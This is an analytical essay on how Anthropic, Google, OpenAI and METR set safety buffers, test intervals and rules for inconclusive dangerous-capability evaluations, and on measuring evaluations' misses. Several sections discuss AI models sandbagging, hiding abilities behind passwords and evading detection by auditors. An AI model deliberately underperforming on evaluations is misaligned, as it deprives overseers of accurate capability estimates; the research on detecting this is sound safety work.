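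Anthropic's 2024 policy estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The current version uses ninefold growth as an illustration. These rates convert the factors into months:

| | At 35-fold growth a year | At ninefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Buffer (6x)** | 6.0 months | 9.8 months |
| **Test interval (4x)** | 4.7 months | 7.6 months |
| **Remainder (1.5x)** | 1.4 months | 2.2 months |

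At the faster rate, the buffer is six months long, as in the invented example, but the wait for the next test can use up more than three quarters of it, leaving six weeks. That is short compared with the gaps evaluators have since measured. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget alone improved results by the equivalent of about ten months of progress.

More frequent tests would leave a larger safety margin. Anthropic suggested that higher levels of risk might call for a test at every doubling of effective compute. With the same sixfold buffer, the worst-case margin would then be a factor of three instead of 1.5.

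### A pass mark for autonomy but not for biology

The sixfold buffer formally applied to every domain, but only autonomy had a published pass mark. For autonomy, Anthropic listed five example tasks that would each take a human expert about two to eight hours. One required the model to write a simple worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Another required it to fine-tune an open model to insult anyone who asked for its birthday.

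A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it triggered the alarm if it passed at least half the tasks. Each try could cost up to about $1,000, roughly the price of eight hours of an expert's time, so all 50 tries would cost at most about $50,000.

This rule could detect quite weak abilities. A model with a 10% chance of success per try would pass a given task 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it had the same chance on all five tasks, it would pass at least three, and so set off the alarm, 77% of the time. Under McFadyen and colleagues' rule of two successes in five attempts, the same model would pass a given task only 8% of the time.

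Anthropic also planned to keep the elicitation gap small in these tests. It would train the model to use a computer and not to refuse, and raise the budget to allow for known improvements it had not yet built. A person would read the records of failed attempts to check whether the testing software had caused the failures.

The policy had no published tasks, pass mark or budget for biology. For both biology and cyber, Anthropic planned to work with experts to identify the threats, then decide which capabilities mattered, then design the tests. An outsider with the test results could have checked whether a model had triggered the autonomy alarm, but could not have checked the biology buffer.

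Even the autonomy figure was ambiguous. The policy's main text defines the threshold as a 50% success rate on the tasks, but in the appendix Anthropic describes the same 50% as a conservative figure that provides the safety buffer. On the first reading, a model that scores 50% has already reached the threshold, so there is no buffer. On the second, the threshold is at six times as much effective compute, at a score the policy doesn't give. With effective compute growing 35-fold a year, the two possible thresholds are six months apart.

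### What Anthropic put in place of the number

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It admitted that its evaluations in one unnamed domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". No available technique could predict a buffer with confidence, so staff had relied on observations and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. If so, a model far below the threshold at one test is unlikely to cross it before the next. But staff still need to know how far below the threshold the model is, and they had not designed these tests to measure that distance.

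According to the same review, some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting a model reason in writing before it answered or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have hidden much capability. However, it informally estimated in its 2024 policy that improvements made after a model's main training are worth a factor of three a year. At that rate, testers who fell four and a half months behind on such techniques would miss a factor of 1.5, which is the entire margin the old buffer left in the worst case.

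The second version of the policy took effect the same month and dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer should be. Staff would instead have to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" below each threshold, meaning the model was unlikely to reach that threshold unless widely accessible techniques improved surprisingly fast. They would also informally forecast how much the model's scores might rise before the next round of tests.

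This requirement could be stricter than a fixed buffer if staff interpreted it cautiously, because it covers future elicitation as well as future training. It could also become less strict without a change in wording, if staff became more optimistic about what counts as far.

Anthropic also lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval made teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. Its latest round had finished three days late because staff were improving their elicitation. The longer interval may therefore have reduced the elicitation gap, but it would have been too long for the old sixfold buffer. Anthropic tracked improvements made after the main training by the calendar because its measure of effective compute left them out. If these improvements are worth a factor of three a year, they are worth a factor of 1.7 over six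 months. Together with a fourfold increase from training, a model could improve 6.9-fold between assessments, compared with 5.3-fold under the three-month interval.

The new rules differed by domain. For AI research, the two-to-eight-hour tasks became a checkpoint below a much higher threshold. A model would reach that threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. Reaching the checkpoint meant more tests and faster preparation, but no longer automatically required stronger safeguards. Anthropic had decided that the abilities measured by its original autonomy tests did not justify those safeguards. Biology had no such checkpoint. For cyber, Anthropic promised only to continue its assessments, so there was no threshold to set a buffer below.

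Version 3.4, Anthropic's current policy, has neither a numerical buffer nor a compute interval. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it separately analyses the risks of any model it releases that is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. It does the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy gives no figure for "significantly", whereas the 2024 version defined a notable increase as a factor of four.

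The wording of one row in the current policy has a similar effect to a buffer. The threshold for misaligned AI systems applies as soon as it is *plausible* that they could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences, so a developer has to act while the evidence is still weak. The rows on chemical and biological weapons apply only once a system has the ability in question. For automated research, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter safeguards, but it has not added any.

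### Google's alert thresholds

Google's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set the test interval at a sixfold increase in effective compute, which Google estimated would make a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. The buffer, given in a footnote, required Google to be confident that a model would set off the alarm before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level.

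The smallest buffer this allows is the same size as the interval between tests. In the earlier example, a model with just under 10 units doesn't trigger the alarm, and by the next test it has almost reached the threshold of 60. Anthropic's buffer was also sixfold, but its interval was shorter, which left a margin of a factor of 1.5 before the threshold.

The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because its rule concerns when a model will actually set off the alarm and so already covers any capability that the tests miss. If a test made a model look as if it had half its effective compute, Google would have to set the alarm at a measured 5 units instead of 10. The need to be confident that the alarm will go off by a certain point also suggests setting it somewhat earlier. But staff can follow this rule only if they have a good estimate of the elicitation gap. The rule also treats compute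 and fine-tuning as alternatives. With the smallest buffer, a model that came just short of setting off the alarm could pass the critical level before the next test if it gained both almost sixfold in compute and nearly three months of fine-tuning.

Google's current framework, version 3.1, has no numbers for its alert thresholds, which may be based on expert assessments as well as test results. The thresholds are still supposed to give warning before the next full assessment, but Google no longer schedules full assessments by compute or elapsed time. It does one before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for a later version only if the model has improved enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. Staff can run lighter checks on new versions in between.

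The buffer therefore has to cover the interval between full assessments, which depends on Google's release schedule and its staff's judgement. If nine months of progress separated two full assessments, the buffer would have to be nine months plus the elicitation gap. A buffer that large is hard to reconcile with the framework's glossary, which places alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels.

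Google's staff may raise an alert threshold if a model reaches it too early, and may lower one or test more often if progress speeds up. Raising and lowering thresholds both make sense if the aim is to keep the buffer the same number of months long. However, the framework doesn't require Google to publish the thresholds or announce changes to them, so outsiders can't tell whether the buffer stays constant.

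### Where Google treats the domains differently

Google is right in principle to ask for less conservatism in AI research, where it doesn't expect outsiders to try much harder than its own staff. Under the formula T + g − b, a domain with a smaller gap needs a smaller buffer to be equally strict.

Even without a gap, a buffer has to cover noise in the tests and progress between assessments. A gap can also have causes other than differences in effort. If a model deliberately underperformed at research, Google could underestimate it even if nobody else was trying harder. Google's own staff might also find better ways to use a model months after assessing it.

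Google's lower tracked levels, which call for proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, also differ by domain. Google has one for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for AI research and misalignment. It has none for cyber, but says it may add tracked levels for other risks.

Suppose the tracked level for biology lies nine months of progress below the critical level, and the tests miss three months' worth of capability. Even without a buffer, Google would then detect that a model had reached the tracked level six months before one reached the critical level. This matters because Google defines alert thresholds only for its critical levels. In cyber, the first formal trigger is the alert threshold just below the critical level. If the tests there miss more capability than the buffer covers, the first safeguards required by the framework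 will come after a model has passed the critical level.

The tracked level for AI research gives less warning than its name suggests, because it measures a model's stealth and situational awareness. A model could greatly speed up research and still be too poor at evading oversight to reach this level, and Google would then have no earlier trigger in AI research either.

### OpenAI's unpublished margins

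OpenAI's framework doesn't give the indicative scores for its automated tests or their distance below the thresholds, so the buffer could be large or zero. It also sets no compute interval. OpenAI tests models before each release the framework covers, and also tests internal agents that are substantially more capable than earlier systems.

OpenAI allows for missed capability in other ways. It takes into account that better elicitation may later raise a model's performance, though it doesn't say by how much. It also begins work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. If a model deliberately underperforms, one response OpenAI lists is to replace its score with a conservative upper bound. This acts as a safety buffer, because adding ten points to a score has the same effect as lowering the score that triggers the alarm by ten points.

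The High threshold in each area also gives warning of Critical. OpenAI expects that by the time it reaches High in AI research, it will have made significant progress on the safety and security work it will need at Critical. High has no level below it, because OpenAI removed its Low and Medium levels in 2025, saying they had played no part in how it carried out its work. A year later, Google added its lower level for biology.

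One of OpenAI's definitions has the opposite effect of a buffer. A model is Critical in AI research if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second condition a lagging indicator. If "several" means three, AI would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the condition applied. The first condition could give an earlier warning, but the framework doesn't specify a test or score for it.

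### A template that would make buffers visible

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the best. It starts with easy-to-run benchmarks as alarms. Each developer sets the scores that trigger them, which should be significantly below those of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. Once a model reaches any of these scores, the developer must run full evaluations and repeat them after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. These intervals are close to those in Anthropic's 2024 policy.

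This is easier to apply in biology than elsewhere because the template includes scores for human experts. On a test about laboratory protocols, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57%. On a second biology test, human experts scored 38% and GPT-4o scored 20%. For cyber and AI research, METR lists only AI models' scores. A developer could therefore set an alarm 30 points below the experts' score in biology, but would have to find its own human baseline to do the same in cyber.

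The template sets no fixed buffer for models that have passed the first alarms. Before each larger training run, the developer must argue that the model will not cross a threshold for which the developer lacks safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument. The permitted increase in training could therefore be smaller in a domain where the tests are less reliable.

METR also asks developers to publish two scores for each threshold. One is the score below which the developer is confident that a model has not reached the threshold. The other is its best estimate of what a model at the threshold would score. The difference between the two is the buffer in points, so anyone could see if a developer's buffer was, for example, 20 points in biology but only 5 in cyber. The current policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't give either score.

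## What happens when the tests are inconclusive?

When tests don't settle whether a model has reached a threshold, a developer can follow one of two rules. Under a *precautionary rule*, it adds safeguards unless it can rule the capability out. Under a *proof rule*, it waits until tests show that the model has the capability. Results that are too high to rule the capability out but too low to prove it trigger safeguards only under the precautionary rule. The wider this range of results, the more the two rules differ in strictness.

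Suppose a developer's test has a standard error of s and the developer wants 95% confidence in either conclusion. Under the precautionary rule, it acts once the score passes T − 1.64s, which works like a safety buffer of 1.64s. Under the proof rule, it acts only once the score passes T + 1.64s, which works like a buffer of −1.64s. These two points are 3.3s apart, or about ten months of progress in the invented example, where s is three months.

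A noisier test makes the precautionary rule stricter and the proof rule laxer. If the error doubled to six months, the band would widen to about 20 months. A developer that follows the precautionary rule has a reason to improve its tests, because better tests let it release more models without extra safeguards. Under the proof rule, poor tests delay those safeguards.

Neither rule corrects for missed capability that the developer doesn't know about. In the invented cyber domain, where the gap is nine months, a precautionary rule with no other buffer would still trigger four months late on average, and a proof rule would trigger 14 months late.

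Developers also rarely say how confident they need to be to rule out a capability. In the same example, requiring 80% confidence puts the alarm 2.5 months below the threshold, while requiring 99% puts it 7 months below. Developers using either standard could truthfully say that they act when they "cannot rule out" a capability.

### Anthropic's decisions on Opus 4 and Opus 4.6

Anthropic followed the precautionary rule for biology when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Epoch AI quotes the announcement, which called the new safeguards, named ASL-3, "precautionary and provisional" because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Anthropic later gave the same reason, saying that as scores improved, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background develop biological weapons.

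The choice of rule mattered in the uplift trial. Anthropic had associated significant risk with a fivefold uplift, and Opus 4 produced about half that. But the unaided group scored about 25% on a scale that ended at 100%, so no model could have produced more than about a fourfold uplift, and a developer that waited for a fivefold uplift before acting would never have acted.

The precautionary rule still left room for judgement. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without the stronger safeguards. Sonnet 4's measured uplift was lower, but the trial was too small to distinguish the two models reliably.

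The effect of a precautionary decision also depends on the safeguards it brings in. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the release, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger in biology came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. The Next Web, a technology news site, reports that until April 2026, 11 months after the decision, the filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic later searched those conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

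Anthropic reached a different verdict on AI research, determining in its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Opus 4 did not cross the threshold. It published the report, which METR reviewed, as practice for later models that would cross it. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 was also below the threshold, but admitted that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to confidently rule out that a model had crossed it. The decision relied mainly on a staff survey, which METR later judged to be weak evidence.

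Anthropic did part of what its policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. The policy called for a written case identifying the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write sabotage reports for all later frontier models that were clearly more capable, so that it would not have to rely only on subjective judgments to rule out a crossing. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 argues that the model has no coherent dangerous goals and could not have undermined the tests for them.

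This reduces the practical difference between the two decisions but doesn't eliminate it. The policy required Anthropic to write such a case for a model above the threshold, while the obligation for a model below it came from a separate promise.

Anthropic did something similar for Claude Mythos 5. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that the company judged the model to be below CB-2, its upper biological threshold, but still added protections against the threat CB-2 covers. The article proposes formal warning levels between the existing thresholds, based on which obstacles a model removes for someone trying to make a weapon. Without such levels, outsiders can't predict which inconclusive results will lead to extra protection.

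### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI's first High rating in biology was also precautionary. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use other tools, as High, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, OpenAI used nearly the same reasoning to give the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex its first High rating in cyber. It lacked definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

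A company's wording often shows which rule it is applying. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI said it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models, including the smallest and cheapest, as High in biology and cyber. A developer can do this without having shown that a model is High. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI's name for the AI research category, it said that none of the three "reach" High.

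In August, OpenAI applied the precautionary rule to Critical, its highest level of cyber capability. It announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, having rated every earlier model High at most. Twenty-five days later, after more tests, OpenAI said it believed Astra met the threshold. A proof rule would have allowed work with the model to continue under the old controls for those 25 days. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists some of the safeguards that followed the rating, including stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies of the model.

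Here the precautionary decision turned out to be right, and OpenAI found out within a month. That was possible because experts can test cyber capabilities by attacking real software. Nobody can settle the question about novices and biological weapons in the same way, so a precautionary rating in biology may stay provisional for years.

OpenAI's most recent new rating is in AI self-improvement. According to its November system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and that its sister model Sol does not. OpenAI states this as a finding and doesn't cite uncertainty as a reason for the rating. METR's results for the previous Astra on week-long tasks make it plausible that the new model helps a researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would.

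OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first *externally released* model at this level, which leaves open whether an internal model reached it earlier. Mowshowitz credits the company with admitting the result "rather than dodging", but doubts that the extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when they mattered most.

He would also worry more about whether the new models are Critical in biology if they were not already Critical in cyber. Some safeguards, such as protection against theft of the weights, work against both dangers. Safeguards adopted because a model crossed the threshold in one domain can therefore reduce the harm from missing a crossing in another, though a filter for hacking requests does not stop questions about biological viruses.

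### Google's alerts

Google has a formal middle category for models that reach an alert threshold but not the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) also sets a precautionary rule for every domain: if staff cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, they record it as "cannot rule out" and apply safeguards accordingly. This rule goes further than the wording of Google's biology and cyber levels, which doesn't mention doubt.

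Three models in a row reached the cyber alert threshold: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro. Each time, Google concluded that the model was below the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold by solving 11 of 12 hard challenges set at the level of an experienced professional, while the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. Staff gave models between 10 and 200 attempts and counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. They also counted two challenges that Gemini 3 Pro had solved through unintended shortcuts, because experts thought it could probably have solved them properly.

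Google based the rule-out on a newer and harder set of 13 challenges, each simulating a complete attack. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them from start to finish. If these challenges are a random sample of such attacks, the model could still carry out up to 21% of them, at 95% confidence. Whether that would matter depends on how Google translates scores into estimates of harm. Its experts studied more than ten major attacks of the past 15 years, estimated what each stage had cost, and considered how much AI could reduce those costs. Google has not published what score on the new challenges would correspond to the critical level.

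Once Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold, the threshold could give no further warning, because every stronger model was bound to reach it too. Google then had only the experts' judgement to tell whether those models had reached the critical level. It kept cyber safeguards in place throughout, which limits the harm if the experts were wrong.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the biological alert threshold, and at first Google could not rule out that the model was at the critical level. Further analysis convinced staff that it was not. In September 2025, Google revised its framework to focus more directly on expected real-world harm. Two months later, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new biological alert threshold, although the model was significantly better than Deep Think at planning DNA cloning and about as good at troubleshooting virology experiments.

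Google had reasons to trust written tests less. Its red-teamers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and rarely gave instructions detailed enough to act on. Google also had preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices. These findings fit the evidence that written tests overstate practical help. But Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the alert that Deep Think had triggered, despite scoring as well or better, so the revision made the alert less strict on the written tests. Google kept its biological safeguards on as a precaution, and the change had no immediate effect on users.

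### How Anthropic reworded two thresholds

Google can also reset an alert threshold without revising its framework, because the alert is an internal setting. Anthropic changed the nominal thresholds themselves, rewording the one for novel weapons in May 2026 and the one for automated research in July. The table paraphrases the April wording (version 3.1 of the policy) and the current wording.

| | April 2026 | Since May or July 2026 |
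|---|---|---|
| **Novel weapons: the model's role** | Significantly helps threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Substitutes for scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
| **Novel weapons: the damage** | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |
| **Automated research: the pace** | Double the pace expected without AI's contribution | Double that pace and also double the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much |
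| **Automated research: the outlook** | The trend *could* lead to even greater acceleration | The trend *seems likely* to lead to even greater acceleration |

Anthropic said it changed the novel-weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The new description of the model's role is harder to meet, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing a world-leading specialist. But the new description of the damage is easier to meet, because it includes weapons about as destructive as COVID-19.

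The first part seems to have mattered more. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that its models may provide significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. The April threshold was based on significant help, though the models might still have fallen below it if they could not help with weapons far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic would have had to argue that they could not, but under the new wording it no longer needed to.

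The timing is also grounds for suspicion, because the new wording took effect on May 26, two days before Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz had already complained that requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient" before the February rewrite. But he preferred open changes to silent ones, and Anthropic recorded both the May and July revisions in a public changelog. Such a record shows that a threshold changed, but readers still have to work out whether it became stricter or laxer.

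The threshold for automated research has changed more often. In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the pace of progress itself and added an alternative threshold, a model that could replace the company's whole research staff. That alternative has not changed since.

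The April wording left open whether the threshold is met when AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stays constant because other sources of progress are running out. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that it is not. The threshold is meant to capture the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI, and a constant pace may never speed up. Anthropic conceded that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

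Suppose the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed was one unit of progress a year, and the pace without AI would now be half a unit. If AI doubles that to one unit, progress is fast enough for the April wording. The July wording requires two units, so AI would have to speed up research fourfold. If progress without AI had not slowed down, the two versions would require the same pace. The July wording adds a condition and removes none, so it can never take effect earlier than the April wording on the same evidence.

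The change from "could" to "seems likely" also moves this part of the threshold from something like a precautionary rule towards one that requires proof. That affects how the threshold treats inconclusive evidence, which is what Anthropic now has. According to The Next Web, the August Risk Report described the company's research as significantly faster because of Claude, but not yet twice as fast. By November, the redacted METR study that Newsroom America described suggested that AI might be doubling the pace at Anthropic. If the study compares that pace with what it would be without AI, the result bears directly on the April threshold, but the July threshold also depends on how fast progress used to be.

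Anthropic's reasoning is sound if the only concern is runaway progress. But this threshold's safeguards also include security against the best-resourced thieves and the company's own insiders. A stolen model that can do the work of a research team is just as useful to a thief when other sources of progress have slowed down.

### Is there a pattern by domain?

Developers appear more cautious about weapons than about AI research. Anthropic added safeguards for biology because it could not rule out a capability, and OpenAI did the same for biology and cyber. For AI research, Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 below the threshold despite its doubts, and OpenAI announced a High rating only after finding that a model had the capability.

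Comparing Anthropic's two decisions gives the best evidence for such a pattern, because the company and the general approach were the same. But its doubts may have been stronger in the first case. In 2025 it said that clearly ruling out the relevant capability was impossible, while in 2026 it said only that confidently doing so was getting harder. Other decisions about AI research capabilities involved little doubt. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored far below Google's alert threshold on research tasks.

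Another possibility is that developers are more cautious about lower thresholds than higher ones. Opus 4 was near the threshold for helping novices, whereas Opus 4.6 would have had to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work to reach its threshold. Anthropic's September decision on Mythos 5.1 supports this explanation. It was about biology, but it concerned the upper threshold, and Anthropic again concluded that the model was below it despite some uncertainty. OpenAI's decision on Astra is evidence against this explanation, since OpenAI acted on doubt about its highest cyber threshold.

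Decisions could also depend on whom the safeguards inconvenience. Biology filters mostly affect customers, while restrictions on AI research slow down the developer's own staff. But no company has given this as a reason, and OpenAI interrupted its own work with Astra over cyber. With so few decisions and no stated confidence levels, we can't separate a preference for certain domains from differences in evidence, timing and threshold height.

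The choice of rule probably matters least in cyber, where tests can narrow the band fastest. SecureBio argues that the dangerous level of capability was better defined in cyber than it would be in biology, where capability is also harder to observe and measure. In AI research, the interval around Opus 4.6's time horizon alone covered 13 months of progress.

From the policies, one would expect the opposite pattern. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems applies as soon as sabotage is plausible, and Google uses the phrase "cannot rule out" in its level for stealth and situational awareness. But Google treats that level as exploratory and, as of November 2025, had no explicit criteria for deciding when the risk was acceptable.

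## How can an evaluation's misses be measured?

To calculate a test's sensitivity, an evaluator needs models known to have the capability and a count of how many the test flags. Aircraft engineers can test their inspection methods on cracks of known length, but the test is often the only evidence of what an AI model can do. If the score is low, the model may lack the capability or the test may have missed it, and more results of the same kind won't show which. Evaluators therefore need evidence of the model's true capability from another source.

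### Models trained to hide an ability

One option is to make a *positive control*, a model known to have a capability, by training a capable model to hide what it can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password measures the model's true ability, and an elicitation method is good if it gets close to that score without the password.

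In an invented example, a locked model solves 60% of problems with the password and 10% without it. If an evaluator who doesn't know the password gets the model to solve 50%, the evaluator's method has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden percentage points. The elicitation gap is the remaining 10 points.

Greenblatt and colleagues hid models' abilities to write code, solve mathematics problems, answer a multiple-choice exam and explain errors in code. When a task required a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. The multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one set of problems also recovered hidden ability on others, even some locked with a different password. But when the examples came from a weak model, scores stayed below the true level no matter how many were used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards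 a model for good answers, often worked without good examples if evaluators could recognise a good answer.

Fine-tuning is therefore least reliable when a model knows more than the people who write the examples, which is a problem for thresholds about scarce specialists, such as Anthropic's upper biological threshold.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a blind experiment with two teams. The first team trained five models, two that sandbagged by hiding an ability and three decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It read transcripts, tried prompts and monitored the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three decoys. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified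 two correctly, the same score it would have got by flagging every model.

Training was much better at recovering the hidden abilities than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought both sandbaggers up to full performance, but it sometimes improved the decoys too. Confusing the two matters less for a capability threshold, because the developer needs to know what a model can do, not why it scored lower before. But examples from other tests did not work, so evaluators need at least one correct answer to the kind of task they are worried about.

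Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate detection rates. If a method works on both of two controls, its true success rate could still be as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. To establish a sensitivity of at least 90%, evaluators would need 29 controls with no misses. The controls would also have to differ, but both sandbaggers in this experiment came from the same base model.

Controls that are too easy to unlock make every elicitation method look good. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report that simple prompting or further training unlocks many earlier controls. They argue that a good control withholds only what its overseer would also have missed, keeps withholding it under pressure, and can be shown to still have the ability. They built a control for finding flaws in code that does better on these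 criteria, though stronger methods might still unlock it. Password-locked models are still used. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), for example, uses them along with a hardened version.

A model can also serve as a control without special training if other evidence shows that it has the ability being tested. GPT-6 Astra attacked a hardened browser in OpenAI's tests but solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges, so it could serve as a control for those challenges. One such model can show that a test misses a capability, but not how often.

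### Retesting with better techniques

Developers can rerun an old test on an old model with newer prompts, tools or agent software. If the model solves more tasks without cheating, the first test missed some of its capability.

A better set-up can raise a model's score by a very large amount. *ClawsBench* (2026) gave six models office tasks in simulated workspaces. They completed between 0% and 8% of the tasks with basic agent software, and between 39% and 63% with extra instructions and guides to the tools. In many of the failed runs, the model had stopped within three steps, so the low scores mostly reflected missing information. With full instructions, the five best models were within 10 points of one another, so the choice of set-up affected scores much more than the choice among those five.

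A retest gives only a lower limit on the original gap, because later techniques may reveal still more capability. It also measures the gap for an old model, and newer models may have a larger one. Web access during the retest can make the gap look too large, since the answers may have appeared online after the first test.

### Compute-equivalent gain

An improvement of ten points can be large on one test and small on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such improvements into a common unit. The *compute-equivalent gain* of a technique is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. The calculation has four steps:

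1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute C.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the new technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, one technique improved how a second model chose among possible solutions to a mathematics problem, which raised the score by 8 points. Using about 200 times as much training compute had raised the score by 20 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the technique raised the score as much as multiplying training compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

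Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. The fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Anthropic estimates that effective compute grows 35-fold a year. At that rate, a fivefold gain equals about five months of progress and a twentyfold gain about ten.

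A newer estimate covers models trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* put the gain from this method at about tenfold in 2025, with a plausible range from no gain to a hundredfold. For one Anthropic model, about half the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think longer. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

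This unit lets evaluators compare gaps directly with buffers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggested that regulators could set buffers in equivalent training compute to allow for later improvements. If a test leaves out techniques worth a factor of ten and the developer has a sixfold buffer, the alarm will sound when the model has about 1.7 times the effective compute needed to reach the threshold.

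However, the estimates can be badly wrong. If more training barely improves a test score, even a technique that improves it modestly will seem equivalent to an enormous amount of extra training compute. Davidson and colleagues calculated a 1.2-million-fold gain for one combination of techniques on a mathematics benchmark, and considered some of their figures implausibly high. They also suspect that combining techniques yields less than the product of their separate gains.

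The gain can also depend on the model's size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measured gains on a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, and distinguished improvements that depend on scale from those that help models of every size. A developer can't assume that a gain measured on a small model will be the same for its largest one.

### More effort and second teams

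Evaluators can increase the effort in steps and extrapolate, without waiting for better techniques. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites studies in which accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the compute a model used to answer. In AISI's cyber example, success rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. If the trend continued, the model would reach 50% at about 660 million tokens. A run with the 50-million limit cost AISI $10 on average, so each attempt at 660 million would cost about $130. If a 50% success rate would cross the threshold, the developer could not use the 30% score to rule out a crossing, because many attackers could afford $130 per attempt.

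The line may not continue past the largest budget tested. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models without reasoning training reached a plateau that extra compute could not overcome. Evaluators can check their extrapolation by fitting the line to the smaller budgets and seeing whether it predicts the result at the largest one. Even if it does, the line estimates only the effect of a larger budget, and extra tokens may not help a model that lacks a tool it needs.

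A second team can find capability that the first one missed. In an invented example, team A gets a model to solve 40 tasks and team B gets it to solve 30 tasks from the same set. Both teams succeed on 24 of the tasks, so team A found 80% of what team B found. If the teams' misses are independent, team A's sensitivity to individual tasks is about 80%, and the model can solve about 50 tasks. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in a second.

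If the two teams use similar software, they will tend to miss the same tasks. With 28 tasks in common instead of 24, team A's sensitivity would appear to be 93%, but the overlap might be higher only because the teams share the same blind spots.

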